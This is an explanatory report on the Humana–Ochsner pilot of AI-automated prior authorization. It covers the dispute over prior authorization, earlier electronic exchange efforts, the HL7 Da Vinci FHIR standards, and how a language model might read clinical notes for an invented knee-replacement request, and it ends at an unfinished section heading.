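# The Humana and Ochsner pilot of AI-automated prior authorization

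## What is prior authorization, and why is it disputed?

In December 2026, the US health insurer Humana and Ochsner Health, a hospital system in Louisiana, announced a pilot that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to automate most of prior authorization (Pifer Parduhn, *Humana, Ochsner partner on AI prior authorization pilot*, 2026). Prior authorization is an insurer's decision, made before a patient receives care, about whether to cover that care. It can apply to a prescription, a procedure or another medical service (Fortune, 2025). The decision concerns only payment. A patient whose insurer refuses to cover a scan may still have it if someone else pays, but in practice many patients go without.

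Insurers say most care does not need prior authorization. UnitedHealthcare, the largest US health insurer, says it requires approval for only 2% of its medical services, according to Word & Brown's *Doctors Skeptical of Insurers’ Pledges to Rein in Prior Authorization*. The total is still large. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, announced in spring 2026 that participating plans had eliminated 11% of their prior authorizations for a range of medical services, or 6.5 million, which implies that they had been handling about 59 million.

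### One request, from order to answer

A doctor might order an MRI scan of the lower back for a 70-year-old patient with pain running down one leg. Ordinary care like this often needs prior authorization. Fierce Healthcare's *Humana makes commitments to streamline prior authorization process* (2025) listed colonoscopies, echocardiograms and some CT and MRI scans among the services for which Humana planned to drop the requirement by the start of 2026.

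A staff member at the doctor's practice first has to find out whether the patient's plan requires approval for the scan. Rules differ between insurers, and between plans from the same insurer, so the staff member looks up the scan's billing code on the insurer's website or phones to ask. *Only 1 in 3 doctors trusts insurers’ prior authorization promises* (Henry, 2026) describes a survey in which 62% of physicians said it was difficult to tell whether a medical service needed approval. The electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patient records and orders, can display the requirements for drugs, but 27% of the physicians said the requirements it displayed were rarely or never accurate.

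If the scan does need approval, the practice has to show that the patient meets the insurer's coverage criteria, the written clinical conditions for covering a service. For a back MRI, these might be several weeks of physical therapy without improvement, or a warning sign such as weakness in the leg. The evidence is in visit notes, therapy records and old X-ray reports, some of which may be at another clinic. A nurse or assistant finds the right pages, fills in a form and sends everything by fax or through a web portal, or goes through the case over the phone. Henry reports that physicians still say the phone is the most common method for medical services.

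A clerk at the insurer, or at a company the insurer pays to run its reviews, checks that the request is complete. A reviewer, typically a nurse, then compares the records with the criteria and approves the request if they match. If they do not, the reviewer asks for more records or passes the case to a physician working for the insurer, who can approve it or issue an adverse determination, a decision to deny or reduce coverage. Humana says that since January 2026 it has decided at least 95% of complete electronic requests within one business day. This figure excludes incomplete requests, even those missing only one therapy note, and the one-day period does not include the hours a practice spends collecting records.

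An insurer may deny a request simply because a page is missing, in which case the practice can send it again with that page. If the disagreement is clinical, the insurer may offer or require a "peer-to-peer review", a phone call in which the treating doctor argues the case with a physician or other representative of the insurer. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body of US physicians, found in its 2024 annual survey that 65% of physicians had to take part in such calls at least sometimes. Of those physicians, only 16% said the insurer's representative often or always had the right qualifications.

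The last resort is a formal appeal, which asks the insurer to reconsider and can later go to reviewers outside the company. Many doctors skip it. Common reasons in the 2024 survey included that they expected an appeal to fail based on past experience, cited by 67% of physicians, and that the patient could not wait, cited by more than half. Meanwhile, the patient with the sore leg goes without the scan or pays for it out of pocket.

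### Humana and Ochsner

Humana is one of the largest US health insurers. Its revenue was $129.7 billion in 2025 (Becker's Payer Issues, *Humana posts $796M loss in Q4*, 2026) and $80.5 billion in the first half of 2026 (Humana, 2026). Its medical plans had about 15 million members at the end of 2025 (Humana, 2026).

Humana's main business is Medicare Advantage. These are private insurance plans that contract with the US government to provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal program for older and some disabled people. KFF's *Medicare Advantage in 2026* (2026) puts enrollment in such plans at 35 million people, 55% of those eligible. Humana holds 20% of that market, up from 17% a year earlier. It had 7.04 million members in February 2026, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Medicare Advantage grows less than 1% during annual enrollment* (2026). Medicare Advantage made up 85% of the revenue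 of Humana's insurance segment, according to the company's 2024 annual report, which it cited in a court filing (Humana, 2025). One federal agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), therefore sets the rules for most of what Humana does, including prior authorization.

Ochsner is a regional organization. In March 2021, Humana and Epic, the company whose EHR Ochsner uses, described it as Louisiana's largest nonprofit academic health system. An academic health system also trains doctors and does research. Although Ochsner has no shareholders, it still has to pay the staff who seek approvals, and it earns nothing from a procedure that doesn't happen because an insurer refused to approve it.

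### Why insurers check first

Insurers defend prior authorization as a way to screen out care that is unnecessary or could harm the patient. In July 2025, Humana promised to cut back its requirements but said it would preserve the "checks and balances" that protect patients by reviewing the most "high-cost, high-risk treatments" in advance.

The cost argument for prior authorization is based on how US health care is paid for. Doctors and hospitals often earn more when they provide more care, and patients who pay only a small part of the bill have little reason to question an extra scan. An insurer that reviews the bill only after treatment must either pay it or dispute care that has already happened, which sometimes leaves the patient with the debt. Reviewing the order before treatment avoids that dispute. It may also deter doctors from ordering doubtful care, because they know someone will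 compare the order with written criteria.

Federal officials make much the same case for prior authorization in Medicare, which is running a trial of AI to preapprove several services. They say the practice can help reduce fraud and contain costs, as Tahir reported in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026). Doctors and patients told Tahir the trial was "horrendous" and full of red tape.

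Insurers also say the process is faster and more lenient than its reputation suggests. UnitedHealthcare says it approves around 92% of requests, in less than 24 hours on average. Critics can cite the same figure as evidence that most of the paperwork leads to care the doctor had ordered anyway. Insurers can reply that the remaining 8% includes the expensive mistakes, and that doctors would submit many more doubtful orders without the check. That may well be right, but an approval rate cannot show it, and testing it requires comparing spending with and without the requirement.

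Insurers also have a financial interest in the outcome. The government pays a Medicare Advantage plan a set monthly amount for each member, so the plan keeps more of that money when it covers less care. Humana spent 90.2% of its premiums on medical costs in 2025, and its net income of nearly $1.2 billion was less than 1% of revenue, so a small change in how much care members use makes a big difference to its profit. This incentive does not make Humana's denials wrong, but it explains why doctors are slow to take the safety argument at face value.

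### What doctors object to

The AMA complains that prior authorization holds up necessary care along with unnecessary care, and leaves doctors and patients to sort out the problem. Most of the figures on this side of the dispute come from the AMA's own survey. West's *Prior Auth Still Adversely Affecting Physicians Despite Health Insurers’ Pledge* describes the latest edition, a 44-question online survey of 1,000 practicing physicians conducted in December 2025. The sample included 600 specialists and 400 primary care physicians, all of whom provided at least 20 hours of patient care a week.

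The table compares the main results the AMA published from this edition with those from a year earlier. The latest figure on evidence comes from Medical Economics (2026).

| What physicians reported | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization delays necessary care | 93% | 95% |
| It at least sometimes leads patients to abandon treatment | 82% | 79% |
| It has led to a serious adverse event for a patient | 29% | 26% |
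| It has a negative effect on clinical outcomes | 94% | 92% |
| Criteria are rarely or never based on evidence | 31% | 35% |
| Requests per physician per week | 39 | 40 |
| Hours of physician and staff time per week | 13 | 13 |

The survey results changed very little in a year. It is too early to judge the reforms that about 60 insurers promised in June 2025, because the AMA ran the survey just before the first major deadline, in January 2026. The workload figures are the most useful for judging automation. Thirteen hours for 40 requests comes to about 20 minutes of work per request, and 40% of physicians employ staff who work only on prior authorization. In the comparison between insurers, 65% of physicians called Humana's burden high or extremely high, second only to UnitedHealthcare's 75%.

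The AMA is an interested party because it represents physicians and runs a public campaign, FixPriorAuth, against the practice in its current form. Its survey asks for physicians' impressions, including how often insurers deny their requests and their "perception" of the effect on burnout, and nobody checks the answers against records. For the 2024 edition, the AMA drew its sample from a panel run by the medical website Medscape and kept only physicians who complete prior authorizations in a typical week, so that edition's averages describe only doctors who deal with the process.

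Some of the headline numbers also sound worse than the answers behind them. The 26% for serious adverse events is the share of physicians who recall at least one such case, not a rate per patient or request. The 82% for abandoned treatment in the 2024 edition combines the 60% who answered "sometimes" with the 22% who answered "often" or "always". I would not dismiss the whole result on these grounds, no matter how much we allow for bias.

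 Even a much lower figure would mean that many patients drop care their doctors thought they needed.

Physicians also dispute the claim that prior authorization saves money. In the latest edition, 88% said it increases the overall use of health care. Three-quarters cited ineffective first treatments, which can happen when an insurer requires a patient to try a cheaper drug before the one the doctor chose, 73% cited additional office visits, and nearly a third cited hospital stays. These are plausible ways for costs to rise, but the answers include no dollar amounts, so they don't show whether the extra care costs more than the care that insurers avoid paying for.

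If automation made prior authorization faster, it would reduce the delays and the 13 hours a week spent on requests, but it would not address some doctors' objection that the criteria themselves are unsound. Six in 10 physicians also told the AMA they were concerned that AI may increase denial rates further.

### Electronic exchange and AI

Much of the recent progress in prior authorization has been in electronic exchange, which people easily confuse with AI. In electronic prior authorization, the request and the answer travel between computer systems instead of by fax, phone or web portal, which doesn't have to involve AI. For the back MRI, the practice's software could send the billing code and the patient's plan to the insurer's computer, which would look them up in a table and return the answer the staff member would otherwise have phoned for.

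Such an exchange usually runs through an API, a defined way for one computer system to ask another for data or an action. In August 2026, Ochsner was among the first four health systems to adopt an Epic API for faster preapprovals (Hughes, 2026, *Epic debuts instant prior authorization checks at 4 health systems*). Humana has a similar arrangement with athenahealth, another maker of EHR software, that uses FHIR, a technical standard for exchanging health data. The two companies have expanded the arrangement to 180,000 clinicians, according to *Humana and athenahealth Expand Nationwide FHIR-Based Electronic Prior Authorization Across 180,000 Clinicians* (Pennic, 2026).

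Whether the patient finished six weeks of physical therapy, and whether it helped, may appear only in a sentence that a therapist typed into a note, where a lookup table cannot find it. A large language model, an AI model trained on text, can read the note and compare it with the written criteria. Ochsner Health has already worked on clinical AI tools for drug authorizations with the company Latent Health, in a partnership that was extended after 18 months.

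AI and electronic transmission can each be used without the other. A clerk might fax a request that an AI tool prepared, and a request sent electronically might wait two days for a nurse to review it. An insurer's computer can also approve a request by a fixed rule, such as one that covers a certain scan for every patient with a certain diagnosis code. An approval is touchless if no employee of the hospital or the insurer had to work on the request, and it may not involve AI. A company that reports many touchless approvals has therefore shown that it automated something, but not whether it used AI to do so.

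Prior authorization could be improved a lot without AI. Physicians still make 47% of drug requests and 45% of medical requests manually, according to an AHIP survey that Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) cites. Henry reports that only 24% of physicians have an EHR that offers electronic prior authorization for drugs. Ochsner was ahead of most providers because it signed up for electronic authorization with Humana in 2021. The new pilot should therefore be judged by how much AI improves on that electronic process, since a comparison with faxed requests would overstate the benefit of AI.

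## What did Humana and Ochsner announce, and what had they already automated?

The public description of the pilot is only a few sentences long. Pifer Parduhn reported on December 4, 2026 that the pilot uses AI in Ochsner's electronic health record and prior authorization workflow to "largely automate" the request for approval. Humana is already talking with other health systems interested in the technology.

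### What the announcement covers

This wording places the AI at Ochsner, where staff prepare each request before Humana decides it. The orders and notes they need are already in the EHR, so an AI model working there could do most of the preparation. The "request process" to be automated might be only Ochsner's part, so that Humana's nurses and physicians would still decide requests, or it might also include Humana's part, with software approving at least some of them.

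Amy Trainor, Ochsner's chief information officer, described something like the narrower version a few months earlier. In a summer 2026 interview, TechTarget's *Prior authorization automation hinges on human connection*, Trainor suggested that agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps on its own, could pick out the relevant information and package it for the insurer. Trainor was expressing a hope for the future and did not tie it to Humana, so the interview is only weak evidence about the pilot.

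The word "largely" is also vague. The available accounts do not give the share of requests the AI will handle, the pilot's start date, the services and members it includes, or any results. The choice of services matters because coverage for a scan may depend on two or three facts that an AI model can find in the notes, while a request for a long stay in a rehabilitation hospital depends more on a judgment about how well the patient will recover. A high automation rate on scans alone would be weak evidence that the tool could handle the harder requests.

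The accounts also don't describe the role of human reviewers or specify who may issue an adverse determination. For patients, this is probably the biggest gap. If the AI can only approve a request or pass it on, a person still makes every denial. The pilot is a much more serious change if the AI can also deny requests, or if reviewers simply sign off on its recommendations.

The accounts do not name the AI's supplier either. Ochsner already gets its EHR from Epic and its AI for drug authorizations from Latent Health. Humana works with Cohere Health, which sells prior authorization software to insurers. Cohere Health's *How Humana transformed prior authorization to improve care & collaboration* (2025) describes a four-year partnership that had reached all 50 states by July 2025. No available account connects Cohere or Latent to the new pilot. Because Humana is the partner talking with other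 health systems, it probably has some control over who gets the technology, whoever built it. Those talks show that hospitals want something like this, but there are no published results on whether it works.

### The first attempt, in 2021

Humana and Ochsner had used the word "automate" for prior authorization once before. In March 2021, Epic and Humana announced a new phase of their partnership. The subheading referred to the "first health system to automate prior authorizations", but the text called Ochsner "one of the first". The announcement did not mention AI. The companies meant electronic exchange, as Epic's Alan Hutchison explained in MedCity News' *Epic-Humana partnership enters new phase focused on prior authorizations* (2021). Health systems that used Epic would be able to send Humana a request from the EHR and get the answer there, confirming that the patient's plan covered the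 procedure.

Epic and Humana began their partnership in June 2019 and spent the first 18 months mostly on work other than prior authorization. They shared diagnoses, screening results, clinical notes and other clinical information on more than half a million Humana members. Hutchison told MedCity News that the sharing was meant to measure the quality of care and make administrative work such as paying claims more efficient. More than 50,000 doctors and other providers also used a Humana tool inside Epic that showed them, as they wrote a prescription, what the patient's plan would cover.

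This early work is relevant to the pilot because clinical notes contain much of the evidence that a request needs. By 2021, Humana and Epic could move such notes between a hospital and the insurer, though they had set up the system for other purposes. An AI tool that reads notes and sends the useful ones to Humana could build on that system.

The second phase added electronic requests and "member insights", alerts from Humana about overdue screenings or patients who had not been taking a medication, for example. Both would appear on the screens that Ochsner's clinicians already used to order procedures. Ochsner planned to start its own pilots in the second quarter of 2021. Humana and Epic have since extended their link to other paperwork. Humana's *Less Paperwork, More Connected Care* describes a digital insurance card for more than 800,000 Medicare Advantage members at about 120 health systems.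 The card speeds up check-in but does not affect approvals.

### Instant approvals at Ochsner by 2024

Three years later, Philip Oravetz, Ochsner's chief population health officer, gave the first results in the AMA podcast *How to speed up your prior authorization process* (2024). He said that the staff who handle prior authorization now logged in only to Epic and no longer visited insurers' websites. The insurer instantly approved about half of the requests in a subset that Ochsner had defined in its early pilots. If there was a problem with a request, staff could send more records through the same system.

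People who repeat the figure tend to leave out that it applies only to a subset. *With the EHR, half of prior authorizations get instant approval* (Zarefsky, 2024), the AMA's own article on the interview, omits this from its headline, although the text explains that the figure applies to "a select list of procedures". Oravetz also said that answers which used to take days to weeks now took "hours to days", but the article gives the new wait as hours.

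The figure also covers several insurers, and Oravetz did not give a separate one for Humana. Ochsner presumably began with procedures that insurers approve readily, which would make the rate higher than it would be for a random sample of requests. Even when an insurer approved a request instantly, the process was not necessarily touchless, because someone at Ochsner may still have had to prepare the request.

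Oravetz did not credit AI with any of this. In the same interview he described Ochsner as "pretty early on in AI" and expected AI to reach prior authorization "in a very big way" within two to three years. The December 2026 pilot fits that forecast. Ochsner was already getting instant approvals for some procedures before AI had much to do with them, so a similar rate of instant approvals in the pilot, on similar procedures, would not be an improvement at Humana's end. Any gain would have to come from harder procedures or from the work Ochsner's staff do before they send a request.

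Better preparation may reduce denials. Oravetz said that missing clinical documentation was the most common reason for denials, and that denials fell when Ochsner shared records from the EHR, though he had heard worries that giving insurers more data would increase them. He gave no denial rates from before or after the change, so the reported drop is the impression of an executive who helped run the project. It is plausible, though, because if a request would be denied for a missing therapy note, software that finds and attaches the note should help.

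The time savings were still small. Oravetz put them at "hundreds of hours" of staff time so far and expected thousands. In the AMA's survey, a physician and their staff spend an average of 13 hours a week on prior authorization, or more than 600 hours a year. Ochsner treats patients across Louisiana, but its total savings were on the order of what one physician and their staff spend in a year.

### From 30% to 80%

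Oravetz also told the AMA that this way of working would probably be "standard of care" within six to 12 months. Two years later, it was not yet standard at Ochsner. Trainor told TechTarget in summer 2026 that Ochsner handled about 30% of its Humana prior authorizations electronically, compared with 28% for UnitedHealthcare and 18% for Louisiana Blue.

Humana's 30% is low given its five-year head start. UnitedHealthcare was not part of the 2021 project, yet it was only two percentage points behind. This suggests that Humana's special arrangement with Epic mattered less than obstacles that all the insurers shared. Trainor described several. Insurers may not use the same platform as the hospital, and some hand their reviews to outside companies that may not use it either, which Trainor had realized only recently. At a nonprofit health system, the work also competes for money with tools for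 doctors and nurses. Participation was also voluntary until recently. The technical standard had existed for more than a decade, but Trainor credited the new federal requirements with prompting progress.

Ochsner's aim is much higher. "About 80% of our [prior authorizations] should be automated," Trainor said, with people handling the rest. TechTarget also reported Trainor's hope that the new APIs would push electronic adoption "into the 80s". These are different goals, although Trainor seems to treat them as one. Ochsner could send 80% of its requests electronically while its nurses still put together every one by hand.

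Trainor expects the federal API requirements that take effect on January 1, 2027, to cover 50% to 60% of Ochsner's prior authorizations at first. Even if all of those requests moved to the new system, Ochsner would need voluntary arrangements for another 20% to 30% to reach 80%. It has willing partners in Epic and Humana, since CMS's *Additional Use Case* lists all three as early adopters of electronic prior authorization.

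### Epic's requirement check

When the pilot became public, Ochsner was already using one piece of the new system, an Epic API that lets clinicians check whether an insurer requires approval for an order as they place it. Ochsner was using the API when Epic announced it in August 2026. Health systems had previously kept their own lists of insurers' requirements, which take a lot of time to maintain and cause delays when they go out of date, according to Epic. If the back MRI doesn't need approval, the practice can now go ahead at once, and if it does, staff can start on the request sooner.

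The check doesn't read the patient's notes or compare them with coverage criteria, and the insurer still has to review any request that follows.

Epic named only UnitedHealthcare, Aetna and Network Health as live, and Hughes reported the same three. Humana may well have been one of the 16 other insurers testing the connection, which Epic did not identify. Humana had comparable technology running elsewhere by November, when Pennic reported that it resolved more than 70% of requests touch-free through athenahealth's software. The available accounts do not make clear whether Ochsner's clinicians could make the new check for a Humana patient when the pilot began. If they could not, the pilot would need another way to identify which orders require approval.

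### What Humana changed by itself

Humana has meanwhile reduced the number of prior authorization requests. In July 2025, it promised to eliminate about one-third of its prior authorizations for outpatient services (care without a hospital stay) by January 1, 2026. It now reports that it removed the requirement for more than 340 billing codes across 2024 and 2025, and that these codes made up about one-third of prior authorizations for outpatient *diagnostic* services in 2025, a narrower category than the one in its promise.

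Outpatient care includes surgery and physical therapy as well as diagnostic services such as scans, so a third of diagnostic requests is fewer than a third of all outpatient requests. Humana may have meant only diagnostic requests from the start, because every example in the July 2025 announcement was a diagnostic service. The total of 340 also includes codes that Humana dropped in 2024, before it made the promise.

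These cuts will make the pilot's results harder to interpret. Insurers have the least reason to keep checking services they almost always approve, and requests for those services are also the easiest to automate. Humana said it would keep reviewing the most expensive and risky treatments, so the remaining requests are likely to be harder on average than those Ochsner was sending in 2024. An AI tool that got half of them approved instantly would have done better than the electronic system that got half approved in 2024. If Ochsner's staff spend less time on Humana requests next year, part of the reduction will be because Humana requires fewer of them.

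Humana's promise on speed has a similar problem with its baseline. The company promised to approve or deny 95% of complete electronic requests within one business day, and compared that target with its earlier performance of "more than 85% of outpatient procedures". Unlike the target, the earlier figure covered only outpatient procedures and was not limited to complete electronic requests, so the comparison doesn't show how much faster Humana's reviews became.

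The third change, a "gold card" program, would waive prior authorization for certain services if a doctor's past requests had consistently met Humana's criteria and the doctor's patients had done well. Humana announced the program in July 2025 for launch in 2026, and still described the launch as upcoming in its 2026 statement, which covers events up to April. The program could make careful documentation more valuable, because doctors who submit complete requests would find it easier to qualify. An AI tool that prepares better requests might eventually help some doctors qualify, and they would then no longer need it for the exempt services.

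In 2026, Humana also began publishing its approval and denial rates, along with its average decision time and the requests it approved after an appeal. These company-wide numbers are unlikely to show much about the pilot, since one health system in Louisiana accounts for only a small part of Humana's requests.

### What each percentage measures

The figures from Ochsner and Humana describe different groups of requests and different things that happened to them.

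| Figure | Percentage of what | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 50% (Ochsner, 2024) | Requests for selected procedures, across several insurers | Instant approvals |
| About 30% (Ochsner, 2026) | Ochsner's prior authorizations with Humana | Handled electronically, whatever the answer |
| About 80% (Ochsner's aim) | All of Ochsner's prior authorizations | Automated, without a precise definition |
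| 50% to 60% (Ochsner's estimate) | All of Ochsner's prior authorizations | Covered by the new federal API rules |
| About 33% (Humana, 2025) | Humana's prior authorizations for outpatient diagnostic services | Approval no longer required |
| At least 95% (Humana, since January 2026) | Complete electronic requests to Humana | Decided within one business day, including denials |

Suppose Ochsner has 100 requests for Humana. At the rate Trainor gave, it would send about 30 of them electronically. If all 30 are complete, Humana aims to decide at least 28 within one business day. The target might cover more of the 100 if Humana also counts requests that staff type into its web portal as electronic. This is possible because the company contrasts electronic requests with "fax or phone". Humana has made no such promise about how fast it will decide the others.

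If the 2024 instant approval rate applied to all 30 electronic requests, Humana would instantly approve 15 of the original 100. The true number could easily be lower, since the 2024 rate came from selected procedures. The 100 requests do not include services that Humana exempted. To send 80 of the 100 electronically, Ochsner would have to switch another 50, which is more than it managed in the five years after the 2021 announcement.

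## How can a prior authorization request be automated?

For Ochsner to send more requests to Humana electronically, the two organizations' computers need a common format for the information their staff now handle by phone and fax. HL7, which develops the FHIR standard, publishes one through its Da Vinci project, which splits the work into three exchanges. Coverage Requirements Discovery checks whether an order needs approval, Documentation Templates and Rules collects the evidence the insurer requires, and Prior Authorization Support submits the request and returns the answer. Pennic reported that Humana already uses all three with athenahealth.

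None of these exchanges requires AI, but each leaves gaps that AI could fill. The pilot may differ from this general design, since Pifer Parduhn reported only that its AI works in Ochsner's EHR and prior authorization workflow.

### An invented knee replacement

Suppose an Ochsner surgeon orders a knee replacement for a 74-year-old Humana member with arthritis in her right knee. The patient and the five coverage criteria in the table are fictional. Humana's real criteria may be quite different.

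| Invented criterion | What Ochsner's record contains | Form of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An X-ray from the past 12 months shows severe arthritis in the knee | Grade 4, the most severe | Coded field |
| The patient's score on a standard pain and mobility questionnaire is below 50 out of 100 | 38 | Number |
| Body mass index is below 40 | 31 | Number |
| Average blood sugar (HbA1c) from the past three months is below 8% | 6.9% | Laboratory result |
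| At least 12 weeks of physical therapy on that knee in the past year brought no lasting relief | "Finished 12 wks PT for R knee in Sept, still can't manage stairs" | Sentence in the surgeon's note |

She meets all five criteria. A computer can look up the first four in fixed places in her record, but the evidence for the fifth is a sentence the surgeon typed.

### Does the surgery need approval?

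The first exchange starts automatically. HL7's *Da Vinci* guide to Coverage Requirements Discovery names three main moments when the hospital's software should contact the insurer: when a clinician signs an order, when someone books an appointment, and when someone chooses who will carry out an order. The later moments matter because the insurer's answer can depend on which surgeon or hospital does the operation, which the doctor may not have decided when signing the order. Pennic (2026) reported in *Epic Launches Coverage Requirements Discovery API with Ochsner, Froedtert, Denver Health* that the check Ochsner already runs in Epic works at both ordering and scheduling.

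For the knee replacement, Ochsner's software would send the patient's identity, her Humana coverage, the order, and the names of the surgeon and the hospital. It would also send a temporary key that lets Humana's system look up other facts in her record. HL7 requires hospitals to limit the key to the data the insurer needs and recommends that it expire within 30 seconds.

The insurer's system must respond within five seconds in most cases, and within 10 in some, 90% of the time. If it is late, the surgeon can carry on working. The response is a set of codes defined by HL7. One code indicates whether the plan covers the service, another whether the service needs approval, and a third whether the insurer requires more documentation and, if so, whether a clinician, an administrator or the patient has to provide it. The insurer can also return "conditional" or "indeterminate" when it doesn't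 have enough information to decide.

The insurer's answer is sometimes conditional because doctors and insurers use different codes. The surgeon's order describes the operation in clinical terms, while Humana's rules probably refer to billing codes. Since a knee replacement can be total or partial, the insurer may be able to say only that the operation needs no approval if the hospital bills it under a certain code.

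HL7 recommends that insurers look up whatever they need at this first step and keep the questionnaire for facts that need a person's input or review. If the record already satisfies the criteria, the insurer can return an approval number immediately, and nobody has to submit a request. HL7's *Da Vinci* (2026) overview traces this option to February 2024, when federal officials said they would not insist on an older message format for insurers and hospitals that used the new FHIR system. For the knee patient, Humana's system could confirm the four coded facts by looking them up but would still lack the fifth.

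The hospital also needs to rely on the insurer's answer. HL7 requires the answer to be as accurate as what staff would learn from the insurer's website or by phone. The insurer must also keep a record of the answer and take it into account when the bill arrives. But a technical standard cannot by itself make an insurer pay, so the hospital's protection depends on its contract and on regulation.

### What evidence does the insurer want?

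For the knee replacement, the reply is that Humana requires approval and clinical documentation. Ochsner's software then fetches a questionnaire from Humana's system. The questionnaire includes the permitted answers, the conditions under which each question appears, and instructions for finding answers in the patient's record.

Insurers write these instructions in Clinical Quality Language, a programming language for querying health records. An instruction might find the latest HbA1c result from the past three months and enter its value. Instructions like this can fill in four of the five answers before anyone opens the form. HL7's *Da Vinci* guide to Documentation Templates and Rules recommends using only a standard set of data elements, because the instructions have to work in many hospitals' systems.

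The insurer can fill in answers too. Humana would have received the bills for the patient's physical therapy, so its claims data might show 14 sessions, even if she had them at a clinic with no connection to Ochsner. That would help with the fifth criterion, but a bill doesn't show whether the therapy worked. If the hospital's record also has an answer, HL7 gives that answer priority over the insurer's.

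An insurer can send the whole questionnaire at once or release a few questions at a time, choosing each according to the answers so far. With the whole form, the hospital can see every question and the rules that connect them, so its software can search for all the evidence together and warn staff about gaps early. Releasing questions gradually keeps the rules on the insurer's computers, which HL7 says may suit insurers that license their criteria from another company and don't want to reveal them. Gradual release can also save a step, because once the answers satisfy the criteria, the last question can ask whether the user wants the approval number now.

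The physical therapy question is harder because there is no field for a query to check. A staff member could read the notes and type the answer, or attach the surgeon's note. The surgeon could also attest that the patient completed the therapy, which means answering yes without sending the evidence. HL7 recommends that insurers accept an attestation wherever it is enough for their purposes. Attestation can already automate much of the decision without AI, although it relies on doctors answering accurately and takes a little of their time.

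HL7 also allows the hospital's software to fill in answers by a method other than the insurer's instructions, provided that the results are "overall at least as complete and accurate", so a hospital could use a language model to read the notes. It would have to test the model against the ordinary queries to know whether the model meets this condition.

Each answer has a label for its origin. HL7's *StructureDefinition information origin* (2026) lists four: filled in automatically by the hospital's system, filled in automatically by the insurer's system, changed by a person, or entered by a person. Answers with either of the last two labels must also identify the person. A blood sugar value copied from a laboratory result and a language model's reading of a visit note would both get the first label, so an insurer that wanted to check the model's answers more closely would need an additional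 marker to find them.

### How does the request reach the insurer?

Once the questionnaire is complete, Ochsner's software combines it with the order, the patient's and surgeon's details, and any attached records. HL7's *Da Vinci Prior Authorization Support (PAS) FHIR IG*, the implementation guide for this last exchange, requires the software to let staff review the data and withhold some of it before sending. The hospital may turn off this review, and a touchless approval is possible only if it does.

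The package usually goes through an intermediary, which translates it into X12 278, the older format that federal rules require for these requests, and translates the reply back. Few hospitals had fully adopted that format. In a 2022 industry survey cited by HL7, about 28% of prior authorizations were fully automated. Even with the translation, HL7 recommends that the user see a response within 15 seconds of submitting the request.

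The insurer can approve the request, deny it or approve a modified version, such as three counseling sessions when the doctor asked for five. The request can also be "pended", which means that the insurer needs longer to decide. The hospital's software then waits for updates, and staff can add records or cancel the request in the meantime.

Most instant responses are currently of this last kind. HL7 attributes this largely to missing documentation and expects the questionnaires to help. It also reports that the insurers furthest ahead with automation believe they could answer up to 80% of requests in real time, though some of those answers could be denials.

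According to HL7, attestations and coded data can support an immediate decision, but requests that rely on progress notes, therapy notes or reports typically wait for manual review. The knee patient could therefore wait days for someone to review one sentence, even though Humana's computer could check the other four criteria in seconds.

Some requests don't fit the system. Drugs covered under a plan's pharmacy benefit go through a separate standard, and the guide doesn't yet support some details that the older format can carry, including those for home health care and home oxygen. HL7 accepts that some prior authorizations may always be too complex for these exchanges.

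### What can a language model add to fixed rules?

A fixed rule applies the same test to the same data every time. It can compare an HbA1c of 6.9% with a limit of 8%, and anyone can repeat the comparison to check the result. Rules are much worse at reading notes. A search for "PT" would find the surgeon's sentence about physical therapy, but it would also find "patient declined PT" and results for prothrombin time, a blood-clotting test with the same abbreviation.

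A large language model can use the surrounding words to tell these apart. In the knee case, it would first have to find every passage about therapy for the right knee, which might be spread over two years of notes by several clinicians, and then compare those passages with the criterion. The surgeon's short sentence has to establish the length of the treatment, the correct knee, the date and the lack of lasting relief. The model would have to infer the year of "Sept" from when the surgeon wrote the note.

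The model should also return the exact sentence that supports its answer, with the note's date and author. A nurse can check one sentence much faster than a whole chart. A simple program can confirm that the sentence appears in the record, which would expose a made-up quotation. The program would not catch a real sentence about the wrong knee, so someone still has to judge whether the sentence supports the answer.

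When the evidence is incomplete, the system should describe what is missing. If it reports "no end date for therapy", staff know what to look for, whereas "criterion not met" might lead them to give up on a patient who qualifies. HL7 warns that a search may omit data because someone has restricted access to it, so a blank result should not count as a "no" either.

Finally, a tool can recommend approval or pass the request to a person. This step doesn't need a language model. Once the five criteria have answers, a fixed rule can approve the request if all are met and otherwise send it to a reviewer. The model then supplies only the answer about physical therapy, and if the decision is wrong, it's easy to see which answer caused it.

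A developer could instead give a model the whole chart and the written criteria and ask it for a recommendation. This takes less work to set up and may work better for criteria that are hard to turn into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is likely to benefit from rehabilitation. But the model then checks facts that a rule could check more reliably, and its mistakes are harder to trace.

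Models can also help write the rules. Becker's Payer Issues' *Optum rolls out AI-powered prior authorization tools for payers, providers* describes a product from Optum, a health services company, that uses AI to convert insurers' written rules into digital form. A mistake at this stage can do more damage than a misread note. If the software turned "physical therapy or injections" into "physical therapy and injections", it would hold up every patient who had tried only one. But an expert can check a rule once before the insurer starts using it, which isn't possible for every note.

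### Should the AI work for the hospital or the insurer?

A hospital's AI can search the whole record. If the therapy note is missing, it can alert the surgeon's staff before they send the request, when the problem is easiest to fix. Amy Trainor expressed roughly this hope in the TechTarget interview.

An insurer's AI normally works with whatever the hospital sends, plus the insurer's own claims data, but it can still save a reviewer from reading a 60-page attachment. Optum's tool extracts clinical information from the records and shows it to human reviewers. Most insurers using the tool have begun by leaving the decision to a person, according to Becker's Payer Issues. "We do not and will not automate denials," Optum's Dr. Kontor said. That promise covers only Optum's own product. Other insurers and suppliers may choose to automate denials, which the Da Vinci format can deliver as quickly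 as approvals.

Which side runs the AI also affects how much the other side has to change. If Ochsner's model turns the surgeon's sentence into an answer on the questionnaire, Humana can approve the operation with a fixed rule and no AI of its own. If Ochsner attaches the note instead, Humana needs a person or a model to read it. The second arrangement also works with hospitals that have no AI, including those that still send faxes.

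Humana would have to trust an answer from Ochsner's model, even though Ochsner wants the request approved. A tool tuned to win approvals might pick out "finished 12 wks PT" and ignore a later note that the patient had missed half her physical therapy sessions. An insurer's tool could instead give too much weight to the missed sessions. Citing passages from the patient's record helps with both problems only if the tool also shows passages that contradict its answer.

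Asking the surgeon to confirm the answer would make a named person responsible for it, but the check works only if the surgeon reads the evidence. A surgeon who sees dozens of correct suggestions in a row may start approving them without looking, and confirmation would then be an extra click that provides little protection.

### Three ways the knee request could go

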